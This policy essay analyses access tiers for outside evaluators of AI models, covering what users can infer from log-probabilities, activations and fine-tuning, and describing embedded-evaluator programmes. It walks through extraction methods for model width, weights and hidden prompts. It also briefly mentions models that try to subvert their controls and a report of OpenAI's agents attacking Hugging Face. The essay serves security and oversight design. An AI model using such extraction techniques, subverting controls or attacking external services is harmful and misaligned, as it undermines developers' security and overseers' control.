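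The attacks that Charnock and colleagues cite don't require the attacker to download the weights, so keeping the weights on the server doesn't answer the objection about inference. The legal safeguards are more persuasive. Bucknall and colleagues argued that contracts could manage the risk from log-probabilities, and raised the possibility of automatically detecting the systematic queries that extraction requires. Detection would be unreliable against some attacks, such as the one that copied BERT classifiers using ordinary sentences, but a known evaluator with a contract and a reputation would still risk much more by attempting one than an anonymous customer would.

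Developers also object that deeper access takes up staff time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* mentions daily contact and frequent technical discussions with the two government institutes during critical phases of their testing. Staff have to build the secure interface, review code and answer questions, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using shared standards to reduce negotiation. Current efforts to write such standards include the framework in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), who consulted 39 experts, some from frontier developers.

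Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of deeper access might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies already pay for outside assessments that no law requires. This argument is weak because those assessments are mostly black-box, and they take less of the companies' time and carry less risk. Charnock and colleagues make a stronger case for grey-box access, the middle of their three proposed levels, since developers have already offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities to some outsiders.

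Safeguards also take time away from testing. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If code review and enclave setup took two days, an evaluator with five working days would lose 40 percent of the time.

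## Defining access tiers by what can be inferred

Developers usually define an access tier by listing its features, such as log-probabilities or fine-tuning. How well the tier protects a model depends on the tier's inferable set, which is everything a user can recover from those features within a stated budget. A developer who compares tiers only by their listed features may give one group of users something it meant to reserve for another.

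### Why tiers don't form a single ladder

Let *I*(*P*, *b*) be the inferable set of a user with permissions *P* and a budget *b* of queries, money and computing time. Each item in the set needs a note of how completely the user can recover it and how strong the evidence is. Holding two groups of permissions, *P* and *Q*, reveals at least as much as holding each separately:

*I*(*P*, *b*) ∪ *I*(*Q*, *b*) ⊆ *I*(*P* ∪ *Q*, *b*)

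Combining two kinds of access often reveals more than using each separately. For example, logit bias and a short list of log-probabilities together revealed the width of OpenAI's models, which the list alone would not have done.

Tier A ranks below tier B if B's inferable set contains everything in A's and more. This is only a partial order, because many pairs of tiers can't be ranked. For example, log-probabilities with logit bias can reveal a model's width but not much of the memorised text that safety training suppresses, while a fine-tuning service that reports no losses can reveal the text but not the width. The ranking also depends on the user's budget, since a user with enough money can get from logit bias alone what others get from log-probabilities. Two tiers that expose different outputs can have nearly the same inferable set, as with logits and log-probabilities, so a boundary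 between them protects very little.

Intelligence agencies have long used a partial order for secret documents. *Boundaries*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains that each document has a level of secrecy and may also have codewords for particular subjects. Someone cleared for Top Secret can read an ordinary Secret file, but needs a separate clearance to read a Secret file marked "Crypto". With *N* codewords there are 2^*N* combinations, and some agencies have had over a million in use. Bucknall and Trager's 19 forms of access to a model would allow 524,288. Anderson adds that these labels are good at keeping subjects apart, but offer little help when people need to combine information from several of them. Combining information is also a problem for AI access tiers.

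Some access schemes do rank their tiers in a single order. *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis* describes seven tiers for data about people, each of which keeps the requirements of the tier below and adds more. This works because the tiers rank conditions on the user, which can accumulate. An AI developer could order its safeguards the same way, from an ordinary account to a signed contract to supervised work on site. It would still have to decide which permissions need which safeguards, and permissions have no single order.

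### The inference problem in databases

Database designers have long dealt with the inference problem, in which permitted statistics together reveal a protected record. The two averages that exposed a single text's activation are a simple example. Refusing questions about groups that are too small or too large rarely prevents such inferences, as Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* (1979).

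Suppose a payroll database covers 100 people, half of them in London, and answers only questions about groups of 20 to 80. Someone who doesn't know which office the finance director works in can still calculate the director's salary by requesting four totals.

| Group | People | Total salaries |
|---|---|---|
| London staff | 50 | £2.00 million |
| Staff elsewhere | 50 | £1.50 million |
| London staff or the finance director | 50 | £2.00 million |
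| Staff elsewhere or the finance director | 51 | £1.62 million |

Added together, the last two totals count the director twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the first two totals from that sum leaves £120,000, the director's salary, even though every question covered at least 50 people.

Protected information can also leak through related information. Anderson worked on access rules for Wildbook, a system that identifies individual wild animals from photographs. Hiding the locations of snow leopards isn't enough if poachers can look up where to find the mountain goats that the leopards eat.

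The comparison with databases has limits. A database owner knows the formula behind each answer, so they can in principle check whether a set of answers determines someone's salary. Nobody has such a formula for the words of a hidden prompt, and researchers had to train inverters to learn how much log-probabilities reveal about prompts. A database can also exclude the finance director's record from its answers and still be useful, but every answer from a model depends on the model's weights. Finally, copying a model's abilities doesn't involve any protected record.

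### A worked example

A hypothetical company has a model with a width of 4,096 and offers four access tiers, each of which includes the permissions of the tier before.

| Tier | Adds | What the company means to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Text | Everything else |
| Developer | 20 log-probabilities per token, adjustable with logit bias; embeddings from a model built on the main one | Width, weights, hidden prompts |
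| Researcher | Activations anywhere in the network; fine-tuning | Weights |
| Auditor | Weights | Customers' conversations |

The next table gives estimates of what users could infer. The figures combine results from different models, some several years old, so they are rough guides and not predictions for any real service.

| Tier | What a user can infer | Approximate cost | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
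| Public | Many of the model's abilities | Thousands of answers, plus training | High |
| Public | Some memorised training text | $200 for 10,000 passages in 2023 | High for some text, low for any particular document |
| Public | The subject of a hidden prompt | Dozens of replies and a trained inverter | Moderate |
| Developer | The model's width | $200 to $800 in 2024 | High |
| Developer | The final layer, in unknown coordinates | $2,000 to $8,000 (estimate) | High |
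| Developer | Short texts behind stolen embeddings | A few days on five graphics processors | Moderate, and low for long texts |
| Researcher | Nearly all the weights | Activations for about 16,400 tokens | High in theory, but without a published test on a large model |
| Researcher | Books that the model memorised but normally won't recite | Fine-tuning and many outputs per book | High for some popular books |
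| Auditor | All the weights and suppressed abilities | Only the auditor's own computing | Very high |

The figure of 16,400 tokens, or about 12,000 words, comes from the longest feed-forward inputs, which have 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 entries.

Researchers can calculate most of the model's weights, so the step from researcher to auditor is very small in practice. It is the largest step on paper because only auditors receive the weights. Lower tiers can also learn things that auditors can't. A person using a business's chatbot may recover part of the business's hidden prompt, which an auditor with the weights but no conversations can't do.

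The company could redraw its tiers as follows.

| Tier | Permissions | What the company should assume a user can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Text | Many abilities, some memorised text and the subject of hidden prompts |
| Developer | Adds 20 log-probabilities, a block-list instead of logit bias, and embeddings from a separately trained model | More about hidden prompts, but little about the weights |
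| Fine-tuning researcher | Adds fine-tuning, with limits on the learning rate and batch size | Suppressed abilities and more memorised text |
| Internals researcher | Developer tier plus experiments on the company's servers, from which only small, approved results leave | The architecture and anything the results contain |
| Auditor | All internals, on site and under contract | The weights |

The company would have to make sure that banning a token doesn't change the list of log-probabilities. Otherwise a user could ban 19 of the top 20 tokens, keep the remaining one as a reference, read the next 19, and repeat this through the vocabulary.

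Neither researcher tier ranks above the other. Someone could hold both, but the company would have to consider the combination first. If a researcher could compare the model's activations before and after another customer's fine-tuning, they might learn the subject of that customer's data. The experiments should therefore run only on the original model and on versions the researcher has trained.

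### Rules for setting the boundaries

A claim that a tier protects something should specify the attacker's budget. For example, a tier that reveals log-probabilities could protect a large model's ellipsoid signature from someone with $10,000, but might not protect the model's width. The right budget depends on who can share the result. Every customer queries the same weights, so one well-funded group can pay to recover them and publish them. A business's system prompt is worth much less to most people, so the relevant budget may be a single rival's.

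Developers also need to assess permissions in combination. Bucknall and Trager's 19 forms of access make 171 pairs, few enough for a small team to consider individually, and doing so could have exposed the problem with log-probabilities and logit bias. There are 969 groups of three, so it helps to look first for equations that relate the quantities users can access. For a linear layer *y* = *Wx*, someone who knows two of the three terms can often calculate the third. This check covers recovering the final layer from logits and hidden states, recovering deeper layers from activations, and recovering a hidden state from logits and a known final layer. It doesn't cover what trained inverters can recover, which developers have to test by experiment.

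The budget should cover queries that accumulate over time and across accounts. Anderson describes a game conservancy that might release a handful of leopard photographs but not the whole collection, which would show poachers where to set traps. He also describes Aldrich Ames, who over a long CIA career gained access to so many compartments that he could betray almost the entire US agent network in Russia. Under the 40 MB limit per customer in the earlier example, 350 colluding customers could receive as many bytes as a 7-billion-parameter model contains. Users in different tiers can collude too. If a developer has the logits for some prompts and a researcher has the final hidden states for the same prompts, together they can solve for the final layer exactly. A contract may deter the researcher from sharing, but a quota on each account won't detect the exchange.

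An access tier should also cover related models, because they can reveal what the tier is meant to protect. Customers could once use cheaper models to read stronger models' reasoning records, and several LoRA versions of a model can reveal its base weights. A developer who tests each product separately will miss both kinds of leak. The rule is hardest to apply when the developer has already published a model's weights, because anyone can compare them with a new release.

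The information users can infer from a tier also grows when researchers invent new attacks, even if the tier's permissions stay the same. Kembery and colleagues recommended that companies publish their criteria for extending access, withdrawing it and refusing to release a model. They also suggested investigating interfaces that support more uses while remaining reversible, such as fine-tuning services. But closing an interface stops only new queries. A customer who has saved a million log-probabilities can still analyse them with methods invented later, so a developer should consider what users can keep before relying on its ability to reverse an access decision.

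Finally, a single label shouldn't decide who can learn about the weights, prompts, training data and abilities. The designers of a project to centralise English hospital records gave each patient one record with one set of access rules. According to Anderson, receptionists needed to change appointment times, so the system gave them access to patient records, including psychiatrists' notes. A "white-box" tier can also give people access they don't need. An auditor looking for backdoors may need the weights but no customer conversations, while someone investigating a privacy complaint may need only one conversation.

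### Three levels for outside evaluators

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
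|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release; training checkpoints; a version without training to refuse; full reasoning; filters on or off | Unfiltered fine-tuning; choice of sampling method; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | Full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters; fine-tuning with a custom measure of error |
| Training data | Excluded topics and sources; potentially dangerous topics included; subjects of fine-tuning and safety training; the model's intended behaviour | Nothing | Detailed contents; how the company selected the data and protected the process |
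| Deployment | System prompt; tools and permissions | Non-public connections to tools and data; sampling settings | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent, including its safety steps |
| Company's own tests | Statements about the results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts; analysis of how well the safeguards work |
| Safeguards | List of measures; filter design and performance | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules for staff access |
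| Time | At least 20 business days | Nothing | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk, and AL2 for significant increases in ability. AL3 could suit a very large increase, a release that depends on the test results, or a company with technology that protects its secrets during white-box tests. The levels needn't match in every row. For instance, a company could combine AL2 access to the model with AL3 information about its safeguards.

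Charnock and colleagues note several ways the rows affect one another. If an evaluation is short, evaluators may not have time to use extra information. A company that can't allow more time could partly compensate with more information, or with log-probabilities, which give precise results from fewer samples. A company that gives deep access in one respect may be able to add complementary access elsewhere at little extra risk. A company worried about disclosing information could offer deeper access to the model instead. These substitutes are only partial. For example, some backdoors are very hard to find without internal access, even with the full training dataset.

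This advice mostly concerns what makes an evaluation useful and affordable. Replacing information with deeper access could backfire, because a company that provides logits to avoid disclosing its model's width may reveal the width through those logits. The advice about complementary access is safer, because the company gives up little by telling evaluators something they can already infer.

AL2 is also closer to AL3 than it looks in one respect, because the log-probabilities it provides reveal nearly the same information as the logits reserved for AL3. The main difference is that AL3 adds full activations. Charnock and colleagues believe companies can clearly provide AL2 because contracts and technical safeguards can manage its risks. That is plausible for known evaluators, but the same access would be riskier in a service open to anonymous customers.

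### What EU rules require

The levels are also an attempt to interpret the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code doesn't specify what access is appropriate, but it describes three standards that companies could use. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" processes.

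Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum, partly by inference from other passages in the Code. For example, the Code requires companies to give outside evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, along with its reasoning, for monitoring after release. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators probably need the same access before release, since the security risks are similar. This is their reading, not an official one. They also warn that following best practice doesn't guarantee compliance, and that they know about current practice only from public information.

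Article 92 of the AI Act separately lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, either to assess a company's compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access through APIs or other technical means, including source code. The article doesn't define access tiers, so the Commission would have to decide which permissions a particular investigation needs and what its experts could infer with them.

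### What the embedded evaluators received

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

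Log-probabilities and activations can each reveal parts of a model's architecture, so it would be difficult to withhold the architecture by technical means from evaluators who can use either. The exclusion would have to be a rule about what those evaluators may investigate or report. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question publicly.

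Anthropic is developing three access tiers for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. NDTV reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. The tiers depend on evaluators' tasks and publication rights, as well as which parts of a model they can see.

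OpenAI announced its programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors receive some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. The table summarises the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the OpenAI statements Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

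| Assessor | What it is investigating | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Six people inside OpenAI for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Staff on site for six weeks |
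| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Parts of this programme exceed the levels that Charnock and colleagues set out in January. Four months, or even six weeks, is longer than AL3's threshold of 20 business days. Goodfire's study of model internals also appears to go beyond any outside access to a closed model that Charnock and colleagues knew of. However, its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work.

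The main criticism is that none of this amounts to employee-like access. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can withhold information to protect its security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the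 relationships over time.

Concern about weight extraction could justify limits on raw activations, but it is a poor reason to restrict conversations with staff. Restricting those conversations protects other secrets, such as an unusual training method or an embarrassing decision. OpenAI could set separate rules for activations and conversations, making it easier to judge whether each restriction serves its stated purpose.

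### One model under different safeguards

Developers can create tiers from a single model by changing its safeguards. Anthropic gave the US and UK government institutes that tested its safeguards a range of versions, from one with no safeguards to one with all of them. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then adapt it to stronger defences. They also saw the scores from the classifiers that detect harmful requests. A score shows how close a rejected prompt came to passing, so it gives an attacker more guidance than a refusal alone.

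If the versions share the same weights, their safeguards separate what each version can do, but anything a customer learns about one version's weights also applies to the other. For example, a public customer who finds the width of the protected version also knows the width of the unprotected one. Fine-tuning access could also weaken the safeguards on abilities. The developer should therefore assess the versions as one model when protecting the weights, and test each version with its own permissions when protecting abilities.

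### Tiers built into published weights

Safeguards of this kind rely on the developer running the model. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposed tiered language models. Anyone can download such a model and use its public abilities, but using the rest requires a secret key. The key is a list of swaps of attention heads or feed-forward neurons between layers, which together rearrange about 5 percent of the weights.

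The developer has to train the model for both arrangements:

1. Both learn from public text. The movable weights learn only through the keyed arrangement, so the public version comes to depend mainly on the other 95 percent.
2. The developer freezes that 95 percent and trains the movable weights on private data, again through the keyed arrangement.

The second stage minimises

error on private data + *β* × change in the public version's predictions

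where *β* sets how strongly the training preserves the public version.

In tests on a 650-million-parameter model, the keyed version learned Spanish while the public version did not improve at it. When the private data taught the model to follow instructions, the keyed version won over 85 percent of comparisons in a standard test and the public version won about 15 percent. A smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and could recall all of them with the key and none without it. Training the keyed version at every twentieth step added about 5 percent to pretraining computation, and the public version needed about 6 percent more steps than an ordinary model to reach the same accuracy on public text.

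El Feghali and colleagues also tried to extract the biographies without the full key. Fine-tuning the public version on half of them didn't recover any of the others, even after 100 passes through the data. Using part of the key failed until they had more than 90 percent of it. They could partly identify the movable weights from their sizes, with an F1 score of about 54 percent, but not the order to put them in.

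These results are promising for isolated facts. They are less informative about dangerous skills, because the biographies were unrelated, whereas some examples of a skill can reveal the rest of it. An attacker might also be able to check guesses at the key by testing whether the model predicts ordinary text well, as the keyed version does. El Feghali and colleagues didn't test a structured search for the right swaps or an analysis of activations, and they offer no mathematical proof of security. Their largest model is tiny by current standards.

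The method extends to several tiers. In a three-tier test, separate keys unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in order, with each tier keeping the languages from the tiers below. But the public weights remain available indefinitely, and the key for the 650-million-parameter model is only about 13 KB. If an authorised user leaks it, the developer can't revoke it for copies already downloaded.

### How cautious to be

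A developer could restrict access according to the worst inference that seems possible. The best argument for this is that developers can't take back information users have already saved, and they have overlooked revealing combinations before. But applied literally, this rule would prohibit almost any detailed work on activations, even if only small results leave the server. It would also count against public text access, which already lets rivals copy many abilities. Worst-case inference is therefore more useful for deciding which combinations to test than for deciding what to ban.

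Others would grant more access because the leaks demonstrated so far are small and contracts bind auditors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems such as OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face in 2026, because those problems arose earlier in development. The argument that leaks are small is strong for log-probabilities, which have revealed only a small part of any large model's weights. It is weaker for raw activations, where the lack of a published attack on a large commercial model offers little reassurance. Contracts also do little about anonymous customers or a thief who breaks into an evaluator's computer.

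A third option is to set access by user and supervised task. Kembery and colleagues take a similar approach, treating an access decision as a choice of who may interact with which part of a model, and how. One evaluator might receive only a probe's accuracy score, while another studying a training run could work on site with its records. What each can infer then depends mostly on what leaves the server. But a developer who defines the task may leave out the most important question. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots, which a fixed list of questions can't do.

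On the present evidence, tiers based on users and tasks are the best default for internal access, provided evaluators can ask to widen the task and can publish any refusal. An independent adjudicator, as Casper and colleagues suggested, could settle disputes about requests. The developer can't rely on supervision or contracts with anonymous customers, so it must assume they will pool their queries, and it must test the combinations it sells them.
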